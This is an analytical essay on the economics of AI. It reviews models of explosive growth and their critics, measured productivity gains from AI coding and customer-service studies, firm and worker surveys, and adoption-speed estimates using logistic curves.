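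They simulated this with numbers that match recent trends in AI. In the simulation, a singularity follows within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't prevent it as long as AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Five percent is strikingly little, but having AI do all software research is a very demanding assumption, and in Clancy's version of the earlier model the last few percent of tasks matter most. The strength of the loops is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which came out five months later, lists estimating a condition of this kind, with economic feedback included, as work still to be done.

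A feedback loop can also run through data. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data makes AI better at the tasks it already does and lets it take on new ones. Even when AI eventually does every task, automation is slow in the long run. The share of tasks left to people might, for example, halve in ten years, halve again in the next twenty, and again in the next forty. Growth still becomes explosive once the economy can keep adding machines, while wages stagnate. So slow automation doesn't rule out explosive growth, at least in theory, though this result could take a very long time to matter.

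### Would AI find bigger ideas or smaller ones?

All of these models treat ideas as interchangeable units. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) instead models inventions as combinations of existing ideas, some of which are much further apart than others. In one of its examples, Thomas Edison got the idea of lighting homes with electricity by combining his light bulb with the networks that already delivered gas. In another, astronomers used existing algorithms to sharpen the Hubble Space Telescope's blurred first pictures, and doctors later adopted those algorithms for screening patients.

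Firms in the model try to combine ideas, and choose how far apart those ideas are. Combining distant ideas is more likely to fail, but when it works it adds more to knowledge and earns the firm more. The successful firm then has a monopoly until someone invents something better.

AI affects this choice in two ways. It helps with all combinations, but most with distant ones, which encourages ambitious projects. It also helps firms' competitors, so the next invention arrives sooner and each monopoly is shorter, which makes risky projects less attractive. Under certain conditions, the first effect is stronger while AI does a small share of research tasks and the second once it does a large share, so firms try bolder combinations at first and turn to smaller improvements later.

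Knowledge can still grow faster after that point because inventions come more often, but in some of the simulations growth rises for a while and then falls. Bazzichi and colleagues also find that if each invention adds little enough to knowledge, firms choose less ambitious projects than would be best for society.

This is a theoretical result with no data behind it, and the direction of the change depends on the model. Bazzichi and colleagues cite work by Joshua Gans in which the order is reversed: weak AI encourages researchers to stay in familiar fields, and only strong AI leads them to explore. The possibility is still a problem for the simpler models, because if AI made research twice as fast but each discovery half as useful, the stock of ideas would grow no faster than before.

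### Objections to explosive growth

In a critique for the Foundation for American Innovation, Sam Hammond accepts that AI will speed up science and that growth will rise, perhaps dramatically, but he objects to the claim that growth could stay at 30 percent a year.

His main argument is that adding AI workers must run into diminishing returns. He points to Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of guest workers has made each additional worker worth very little. So he expects the 0.32 to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough.

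The comparison with Qatar isn't quite fair, because Erdil and Besiroglu assume that the economy adds factories and equipment along with AI workers. The 0.32 already includes the diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues measured. But Hammond could be right that the 0.32 would not hold at a scale far beyond the data. If it fell to 0.1, β would have to be above 0.9, and a shortage of land, energy or raw materials could easily keep it below that. If β were exactly one, any response above zero would be enough. The disagreement therefore depends at least as much on what limits production as on how hard ideas are to find.

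Hammond also argues that gains from scale in one place may not add up across the whole economy. A pizzeria might get better at making pizza the more it makes, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't help much with those. He cites Charles Jones, who has written that economists have done remarkably little to measure the overall gains from scale that come from ideas. Jones's doubts carry weight because he co-wrote the fishing-out study, the 2017 model and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. The pizza example is weaker, because Bloom and colleagues' figure of 3.1 comes from the whole US economy and so already reflects how rarely ideas in one industry help another.

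Hammond also argues that people can consume only so much. The comedian Jay Leno, for example, owns more cars than he has time to enjoy. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would exceed what people wanted to buy. But investment could keep GDP growing for a while anyway, so this argument is a better reason to expect explosive growth to end than to expect it never to begin.

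Hammond's historical argument rests on work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, so the growth rate slowly falls unless that amount increases. In the United States it has increased only once in 130 years, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity. Hammond expects AI to bring another such increase, followed by a gradual decline in the growth rate. But Philippon's pattern describes an economy in which people did the research, so it doesn't show what would happen if machines did.

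Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, also uses Jones's work against explosive growth. Jones showed that if machines replace all labour, in research as well as in production, knowledge and income become infinite in finite time. Rinehart takes this to mean that explosive growth breaks the models, because it requires firms and consumers to adopt AI instantly and without friction. He also presents Jones as sharing Clancy's worry about pushing growth models far beyond the conditions they were built for, but the passage he quotes only states the mathematical result. That result proves that the model fails at some point, but not that it fails at 10 or 30 percent growth.

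Clancy's own doubts rest more on history. The United States has automated a lot of work and greatly increased research spending, yet growth has stayed at about 2 percent a year. He noted in 2023 that an enormous increase in the computing power used to train AI had not sped up growth either. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines automated small pieces of work, and that engineers had to design each one and reorganise production around it. AI that could do everything a person can do would take over many tasks at once, and developers could improve it partly just by adding computing power. The distinction is reasonable but applies only to AI that capable.

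If AI could do most or all human tasks, Clancy thought there would be a 10 to 20 percent chance of growth running at ten times its recent rate for a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent, and thought there was an 80 percent chance that such AI would arrive this century. By the end of the debate, he said that anything from 25 to 75 percent was reasonable.

They also disagree about how much thinking faster would speed up research. Clancy points out that much of research is waiting for a disease to progress, a crop to grow or a rocket to be built and tested. Besiroglu thinks AI could shorten the wait by designing better experiments, replacing some with simulations and running others in parallel. Instead of launching one rocket a year and learning from each failure, engineers could launch a hundred different designs at once.

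Launching a hundred designs at once would be faster than launching them one at a time, but engineers would learn less because they couldn't use the failure of one design to improve another. The ideas production function represents this with a value of λ below one. Besiroglu accepts that the approach is wasteful, but expects a much richer economy to pay for it.

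## How much AI raises output per worker and per firm

The forecasts and scenarios so far all depend on how much AI saves on a task. Forecasters usually take that figure from experiments on individual workers, but a large saving on a task can be a small saving for the firm.

Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week and spends 30 percent of that time, or 12 hours, writing reports. AI halves the writing time, which frees 6 hours, or 15 percent of her week, but it saves no time on the other 28 hours. If she fills all 6 hours with equally useful work, she gets about 18 percent more done (1/0.85). But if she spends 2 of those hours checking what the AI wrote and another 2 on longer breaks and unimportant jobs, she gains only 2 useful hours, or 5 percent of her week. If a fifth of the firm's staff do this kind of work, the firm's labour productivity rises by about 1 percent. It rises by less if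 the extra reports have to wait for one manager to approve them.

Most of the evidence on the size of these losses comes from software, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records.

### The saving on a single task

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer service, one of the two behind Acemoglu's 27 percent, now estimates that AI raised agents' productivity by 15 percent on average. *Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a gain of about 36 percent for the least skilled agents. Unlike most office workers, agents spend most of their day on one task, answering customers, so little of the gain on that task is lost when output is measured over a week. Cho and colleagues also cite an experiment in which management consultants who used AI on a task it was bad at were 19 percentage points less likely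 to get the right answer.

Programmers in several early trials finished set tasks 21 to 56 percent faster with AI. The first trial to use experienced developers' own work found that AI slowed them down. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial between February and June 2025 (METR 2026). Sixteen developers from major open-source projects picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers thought AI had saved them time, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

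METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents, which are AI systems that carry out a whole coding task instead of suggesting the next line. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, tasks took the ten returning developers 18 percent less time and the new ones 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

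METR doesn't trust these numbers, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The study therefore missed the cases in which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. It was also hard to measure how long tasks took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

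Before the draw, the developers had predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a separate analysis of the data, estimates that AI made tasks 6 percent faster overall and 12 percent faster where developers had expected a substantial saving. Their predictions were therefore somewhat informative, which supports METR's view that the withheld tasks would have raised the average. But 12 percent is far below what most users of these tools say they gain.

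### From the task to the working week

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026. It asked how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was three times, and three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times.

AI can speed up work more than it raises the value of that work, because people use it for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the project didn't really need it.

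Even the answers about value are probably too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 percent of the people it contacted by email replied, and they may well be more enthusiastic about AI than the rest.

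Counting code instead of asking people brings a similar problem. Anthropic's contributors produce on average eight times as much code as they would without AI, according to METR (2026). METR also estimates the effect on their total output, which depends on how much code matters. If 1 percent more code raises a researcher's output by a quarter of a percent, eight times the code multiplies that output by 8^0.25, or about 1.7. If code matters twice as much, the multiple is about 2.8. METR finds that its result changes little if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than this calculation assumes.

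Labour productivity is measured per paid hour, so time saved with AI doesn't raise it if an employee finishes early and reads the news. Workers could also take the gain as higher pay or shorter hours, but there is little sign of this so far. A study of Danish administrative records by Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had only small effects on earnings and hours, according to Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*. The rest of the saving may have gone to employers, customers or idle time, or the saving may have been smaller than people thought.

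METR's respondents would typically give up 29 percent of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers capture most of the value of the tools.

### From the programmer to the finished product

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer proposes to the shared code, usually reviewed by a colleague before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

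The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. He and colleagues therefore compare each developer's output with the same person's earlier output, and control for anything that affected the whole company in a given month. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Starting to use the tools added only about 12 percent, and most of the gain came as people used them more.

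Two stricter methods, which compare each adopter only with people who hadn't adopted yet, give average gains of 14 and 18 percent, but neither is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect by treating the company's surge in early 2026 as a general trend. That is plausible, but almost everyone was using much more AI by then, so the data can't show how much of the surge AI caused.

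The researchers find little sign that developers gamed the public target, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Developers did work about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. But the researchers can't tell how much the extra code was worth, or whether the extra bug fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones made by AI.

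Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in software projects started since 2022. In older projects, output rose by 12 percent, which was not statistically significant. This difference matters for forecasts because many large firms run on old software.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many to check. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also commented on a smaller share of the changes. Changes were not reversed more often, which is somewhat reassuring about quality, but this measure misses defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

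Monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure comes to about $10,000 a year, or 5 percent of the cost of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year. Forecasters need to know how much AI saves after subtracting such costs, which most experiments ignore. The researchers also regard the company as close to a best case, since it set no limits on the use of AI and encouraged people to experiment.

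More code doesn't necessarily mean more software that people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when far fewer people used such tools. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code but published only 1.3 times as many releases. They also worked on 1.5 times as many projects and saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes (called commits), which is the 180 percent rise in coding activity that people often quote.

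Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs, half the value that Korinek and colleagues assume between tasks. If a stage gave the two inputs equal weight, an unlimited supply of code would raise its output by only 26 percent without more human effort.

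Releases are a crude measure of output because one may contain many more features than another. If AI makes each release better, the 30 percent figure is too low. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. Users may need more time to find good new apps, or many of the additional apps may not be worth using.

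The data don't cover software that firms write for their own use, which may be more likely to be useful because someone asked for it. Some of the data come from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools, and at least one researcher has disclosed possibly relevant relationships.

Pull requests come in the middle of this chain, and they rise 2.5 times in Demirer and colleagues' data. If the gain shrank in the same proportion between pull requests and releases at the company that He and colleagues studied, its 46 percent increase in pull requests would lead to roughly 11 percent more releases. This is only a rough guide, because a company with customers waiting for new features differs from GitHub.

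### What reaches the firm

Nick Bloom of Stanford and his co-authors surveyed about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI. *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (Balsinde, 2026) summarises a talk in which Bloom presented the results. The share of firms that use AI appears as about 70 percent in one place and 78 percent in another. About three quarters of the executives use AI themselves, averaging 1.5 hours a week, and employees report 1.8 hours.

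Ninety-one percent of the executives said AI had not affected productivity in the past three years, but only 39 percent expect no effect in the next three. On average, they thought AI had added a total of 0.24 percent to sales over the past three years and expect it to add 2.25 percent over the next three.

The executives' forecasts deserve some weight because they answer in private and without pay, and their past forecasts of their own sales have been accurate. But they have more practice forecasting sales than predicting what a new technology will do. Employees, who may know more about what slows the work down, expect a productivity gain of only 0.92 percent over the same three years. They also expect AI to raise employment slightly, while the executives expect it to cut employment by 1.2 percent.

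*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 US executives, mostly chief financial officers, by researchers at Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. Asked directly around the end of 2025, the executives said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 percent that year. But their answers about how much AI had changed their revenue and number of employees imply a gain of only 0.6 percent. For 2026, the same two measures give expected gains of 3.0 percent and 1.8 percent.

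Baslandze and colleagues think the gap is mostly a delay, because better work takes time to turn into sales. They point out that the revenue-based gain expected for 2026 is about the same as the gain executives reported for 2025. That fits their explanation, but the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives. The developers in METR's study misjudged how much AI helped them even on tasks they had just finished, so it's at least as likely that some of the reported gain never existed.

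The revenue-based figure could also be too high for the economy as a whole. The firms with the largest gains tended to be those that used AI to improve their products or reach more customers, and some of those customers may have come from competitors. Those competitors would then have lost revenue, so total revenue would have changed much less.

Firms' accounts would be better evidence than executives' opinions, but so far they show little about language models. Agyekum's review cites Babina and colleagues (2024), who found that firms with more AI-skilled staff grew faster, mostly by developing new products, and that larger firms gained most. Czarnitzki and colleagues (2023) found that German firms using AI were more productive. Counting AI specialists works well for finding firms that build their own systems, but it misses those that only pay for a chatbot. Agyekum proposes a way to measure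 the effect of generative AI from Canadian tax and payroll records, but has tested it only on simulated data.

AI may save a lot when people use it, even though its effects at firms are small. Korinek and colleagues' values for mid-2026 are a saving of 0.30 to 0.45 in logs on 1.4 percent of the economy's work. Before any extra capital, these imply a gain in output per hour of 0.4 to 0.6 percent, about the same as the 0.6 percent that Baslandze and colleagues derive from revenue and employment. But firm-level totals can't confirm the saving, since twice the saving on half as much work would give the same result.

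The typical firm also spends little on AI. The median firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey has 118 employees and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, or about $300 per employee for the year. The software company with the productivity target spent nearly three times that per developer each month.

### Measured gains and assumed savings

The table shows the measured gains and the assumed savings on one scale. The third column is output with AI divided by output without it, and the last column is the logarithm of that ratio.

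| Source | What it measures or assumes | Multiple | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Customer service, productivity | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| METR, early 2025 | Experienced programmers, time per task | 0.84 | −0.17 |
| METR, second trial | Time per task, new and returning developers | 1.04 and 1.22 | 0.04 and 0.20 |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer, preferred estimate | 1.46 | 0.38 |
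| Demirer and colleagues | Commits | 2.8 | 1.03 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Releases | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| METR survey | Value of work, self-reported | 1.4–2.0 | 0.34–0.69 |
| Acemoglu | Assumed saving of 27 percent | 1.37 | 0.31 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Assumed saving of 40 percent | 1.67 | 0.51 |
| Korinek and colleagues | Assumed for 2030, modest, substantial and extreme | 1.35, 1.57 and 2.23 | 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 |

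The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the trials time a single task, while the two studies of pull requests, commits and releases count what developers produce without holding their hours fixed. Still, Acemoglu's 27 percent is well within the measured range, and Aghion and Bunel's 40 percent is a little above most of it. Only commits exceed the extreme scenario's 0.80, and most of that gain doesn't carry through to releases.

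Using the gain in releases as the saving per task would be a mistake in a model like Korinek and colleagues'. Their model already allows for tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and those tasks also hold down the gain in releases, so their effect would be counted twice. The right input is the saving on the task itself, after accounting for checking and the cost of the AI. No study here measures exactly that, but it probably lies between the gain in releases and the gain in commits.

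Newer tools may make the assumed savings look more reasonable. The most recent data here end in April 2026, and the gains have grown from one generation of tools to the next. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autocomplete raised releases by 10 percent, and the full set of tools raised them by 30 percent. In logs, the effect grew from about 0.10 to 0.26, and another increase of the same size by 2030 would bring it to about 0.43.

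But most of these gains come from programming, which Demirer and colleagues call by far the most advanced use of generative AI. Routine code is also one of Acemoglu's examples of a task that is easy for AI to learn. The people who adopt AI first are likely to be those it helps most, so if the adoption share reaches 60 percent, as in the extreme scenario, many new users will gain less than early ones unless the tools improve enough to make up for it.

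### Why Claude conversations give a much larger figure

Anthropic's estimate from conversations with Claude is a gain of 1.6 in logs, which implies that people finish work five times as fast with AI. This log estimate is about four times the 0.30 to 0.45 from field trials and leading firms.

Estimating time savings from AI conversations means comparing the time a person took with a guess at how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) did this for 5,305 transcripts of its staff's Claude Code sessions, using a language model to guess how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. The estimated time savings for seven people ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher who ran the analysis thought the true gain was substantially lower and called the result a soft upper bound.

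The guess may be too high or too low, but other problems push the estimate up. People give an AI the tasks they think it can do, and do much of the rest themselves. The conversation also doesn't include time spent afterwards checking and correcting the result, and at the software company the reviewers' workload doubled.

Conversations also include work that people would never have done by hand. Suppose someone spends an hour with AI on a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours without it, but is worth 2 hours of that person's usual work. Comparing the two times gives a saving of 19 hours, but the real gain is one hour. Epoch AI makes the same point about its estimate for programmers who work on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Some of their code would have been too expensive to write without AI, so comparing the time taken with and without AI exaggerates the gain in productivity.

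Respondents to METR's survey reported a median speed gain of three times, or 1.10 in logs, but gains in value of only 0.34 to 0.69. Moving from speed to value thus removes between a third and two thirds of the gain, even when the same people answer both questions. The extreme scenario halves the 1.6, which is about the right correction for this problem alone but doesn't correct for the others.

The hours in Bloom's survey provide another check. If employees use AI for 1.8 hours a week and it saves 27 percent of the time, the same work would have taken them about 2.5 hours without it. That saves 40 minutes, or 1.7 percent of a 40-hour week, close to the 1.8 percent that executives reported to Baslandze and colleagues. If the saving were 1.6 in logs, the work would have taken nearly 9 hours, and AI would already be saving the average employee about 7 hours a week. Executives would almost certainly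 have noticed a gain that large. The calculation is less reliable for people who leave agents running while they do something else, because the hours they report may not include all the work AI does for them.

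## How fast and how deeply firms adopt AI

The savings AI offers on a task raise productivity only where people use it for that task. Recent survey estimates of adoption in the United States range from about 6 percent to 78 percent, mostly because the surveys measure different things.

In a hypothetical law firm, ten lawyers each work 40 hours a week. Four of them use AI for five hours a week, and over a month the firm uses it for 12 of its 200 contract reviews. A survey of firms would count this firm as an adopter, a survey of workers would find that 40 percent of its lawyers use AI, and a survey of working time would find that its lawyers use AI for 5 percent of their total hours. Korinek and colleagues define adoption as the share of instances of a task done with AI, so only this share belongs in the forecasters' formula. Here it is 6 percent of contract reviews, but no survey measures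 such shares directly.

### How many firms use AI

The main US source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers about 1.2 million businesses and reports every two weeks. The bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed this to "any of its business functions", according to a Federal Reserve note (2026), so a factory now counts as using AI even if only its marketing staff use a chatbot.

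The share of firms using AI was 10 percent when the old survey question was last asked, in late October 2025 (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, 2026). On the new question, it was 18 percent between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper. Most of that jump came from the change in wording. The share reached just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports a rise from 18 to 22 percent in eight months (*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026).

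These figures count every firm equally, regardless of size. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the 18 percent to 32 percent, because large firms use AI more.

Other sources give much higher numbers. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), but the data come from customers of Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives for *Firm Data on AI*, the paper behind Bloom's talk. They found that 78 percent of US firms, and 69 percent of firms across all four countries, used some form of AI, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026).

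Few firms use AI heavily. About 70 percent of euro area firms use it, but only 7 percent describe their use as significant, according to a European Central Bank study covered in Cyprus Mail's *Euro area firms embrace AI but deep adoption still limited* (2026). Yu and colleagues had a language model score what the large US companies in the S&P 500 index wrote about AI in their annual reports. In 2025, 11 percent had built it deeply into their business and another 10 percent used it in production. Technology companies made up two thirds of the first group. A firm can use AI without mentioning it to investors, so this method probably misses some use.

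The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds that AI adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use it little or not at all. In November 2026 economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that use was "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

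### How much of the work people do with it

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on workers. The researchers survey about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. In May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their job. Since August 2025, the researchers have also shown each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they do and which of those AI regularly helps them with.

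AI use is widespread across occupations, but many workers do each task without it. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use AI. The task with the highest adoption rate is reading documents to gather technical information, where 61 percent of the people who do it use AI. The published distribution of adoption rates implies an average of about 20 percent across tasks. Respondents may not notice AI built into other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

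Someone who uses AI for a task may still do that task without it most of the time. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports the same survey's data on hours. Between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent, while the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1 to only 6.3 percent. Most of the increase in hours came from new users, since the average time each user spent with AI grew by only about a tenth.

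Other surveys also find that many people who use AI do so only occasionally. In a Gallup poll of February 2026, half of US employees used AI at work but only 13 percent used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Among Americans who use AI at work, 30 percent had not used it in the previous week, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). The OECD's December 2026 outlook uses a survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries, run with Ipsos and Google. In most OECD and G20 countries, 60 to 75 percent of adults use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10 percent use it daily for work, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026).

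The OECD also surveyed employers and workers and found that 11 percent of firms that had adopted AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12 percent of firms that had not adopted it, according to Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*, a Russian news report. These similar rates fit with shallow use of AI, although adopters may also be growing faster for other reasons.

| What the figure counts | Percent | Date | Source |
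|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI | 21 | Spring 2026 | TechInformed |
| The same, weighted by employees | 32 | Winter 2025–26 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | 45 | May 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers who use it for a given task, on average | About 20 | August 2025 to May 2026 | Calculated from Bick and colleagues |
| US work hours in which people use it | 6.3 | Spring 2026 | FRED Blog |
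| All US work done with AI | 1.4 | Mid-2026 | Starting value of Korinek and colleagues |

The last two rows should be close, but 6.3 percent is more than four times 1.4 percent. The 6.3 percent is probably too high, since people may count an hour as AI-assisted when AI helped for only a few minutes of it. The same workers say AI saved them 2.2 percent of all work hours, while executives' answers in the Duke and Federal Reserve survey imply a productivity gain of only 0.6 percent in 2025. The 1.4 percent is also a rough guess, because it starts from a count of firms and lowers it to allow for partial use. The true share probably lies between the two, and which figure is used affects how fast AI has to spread.

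### The speed that each scenario needs

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as they run out of new users. Economists describe this with a logistic curve. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a model of rapid AI adoption, uses one for the tasks that firms could automate:

adoption share = ceiling / (1 + e^(−speed × (year − midpoint)))

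The ceiling is the share that adoption eventually reaches, and the midpoint is the year when it gets halfway there. If the ceiling is 100 percent, the speed is easy to calculate from the odds, meaning the share that has adopted divided by the share that has not. On a logistic curve the odds grow at a constant rate, which is the speed:

speed = ln(odds at the end ÷ odds at the start) ÷ years

Korinek and colleagues start from an adoption share of 10 percent in mid-2026, or odds of 0.11. In their extreme scenario, the share reaches 60 percent in January 2030, or odds of 1.5. The odds therefore grow 13.5-fold in three and a half years, which gives an adoption speed of ln(13.5)/3.5, or 0.74 a year. The speeds in the other two scenarios are 0.23 and 0.51.

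| Scenario | Adoption share, January 2030 | Speed a year | Years to go from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20 percent | 0.23 | 19 |
| Substantial | 40 percent | 0.51 | 9 |
| Extreme | 60 percent | 0.74 | 6 |

A lower ceiling makes these targets harder to reach. If people never used AI for more than 70 percent of exposed work, reaching 60 percent by 2030 would take a speed of about 1.0.

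The next table applies the formula to the surveys. The euro area figures come from a European Central Bank survey of about 20,000 people, reported in The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office*. The OECD's figures cover firms with ten or more employees and come from CIOtrends' *AI přepisuje požadavky na dovednosti. Nabídka odborníků zatím nestíhá*.

| Series | Change, percent | Period | Speed a year |
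|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, old Census question | 6 to 10 | October 2024 to October 2025 | 0.55 |
| US firms, new Census question | 18 to 22 | Eight months to mid-2026 | 0.38 |
| OECD firms | 7 to 20 | 2021 to 2025 | 0.30 |
| Euro area workers | 26 to 52 | 2024 to 2026 | 0.56 |
| US employees, Gallup | 21 to 50 | Mid-2023 to February 2026 | 0.50 |
| US workers, used in the past week | 28.2 to 39.2 | Late 2024 to spring 2026 | 0.28 |
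| US work hours with AI | 4.1 to 6.3 | Late 2024 to spring 2026 | 0.26–0.30 |

None of them is as fast as the extreme scenario, and several are close to the substantial one. If the adoption share grew at 0.38, the rate in the new Census series, it would be about 30 percent in January 2030, halfway between the modest and substantial scenarios. In late April 2026, 19.8 percent of firms used AI and 23.0 percent expected to within six months, which implies the same rate. Firms' expectations have become fairly accurate. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21 percent were.

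The 0.38 is still imprecise because the two shares are rounded to whole percentages, so it could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.47. Short-term changes can also mislead. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that the share of Americans working at firms that use AI had fallen by a point to 11 percent on the old question, and described demand as flimsy. Adoption on the new question then rose steadily.

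A more serious problem with counting firms is that a firm counts the same whether one employee uses AI or all of them do, so the count misses any deepening. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for workplaces. The amount of text ChatGPT produced for them grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and fourfold among companies that were already customers in June 2025. The researchers worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, and longer answers would raise the total even if people did no more tasks with AI. But the fourfold rise suggests that counting firms understates how fast use is growing, at least among OpenAI's customers.

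The number of firms using AI can also overstate how much AI use is growing. If the next firms to adopt it are small ones trying out a chatbot, the number rises quickly while the share of work done with AI barely changes.

Measuring adoption by work hours avoids both problems and gives a different answer. Workers report that AI already plays a part in 6.3 percent of all work. If they are right, AI use is already above the 4 percent that the modest scenario reaches in 2030. Reaching the substantial scenario's 12 percent would take a speed of only 0.20, slower than the recent trend, while the extreme scenario's 30 percent would take 0.53, about twice the trend. These forecasts therefore depend as much on how much AI is used now as on how fast it spreads, and researchers know little about current use.

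### Corn, motors and computers

Zvi Griliches made the logistic curve a standard tool in economics with *Hybrid Corn* (1957), a study of how American farmers switched to more productive seed. In Iowa, hybrid seed's share of corn land rose from about 10 to 90 percent in roughly four years, which corresponds to a logistic growth rate of about one per year. Other states started later and often took longer. Griliches found that farmers switched faster where the new seed was more profitable.

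So there is a precedent for adoption even faster than in the extreme scenario. But farmers could plant hybrid seed in the same fields with the same equipment, whereas factories had to change much more to use electricity. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how slowly they changed. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove US factory machinery in 1899 and about half around 1920, an adoption speed of about 0.15.

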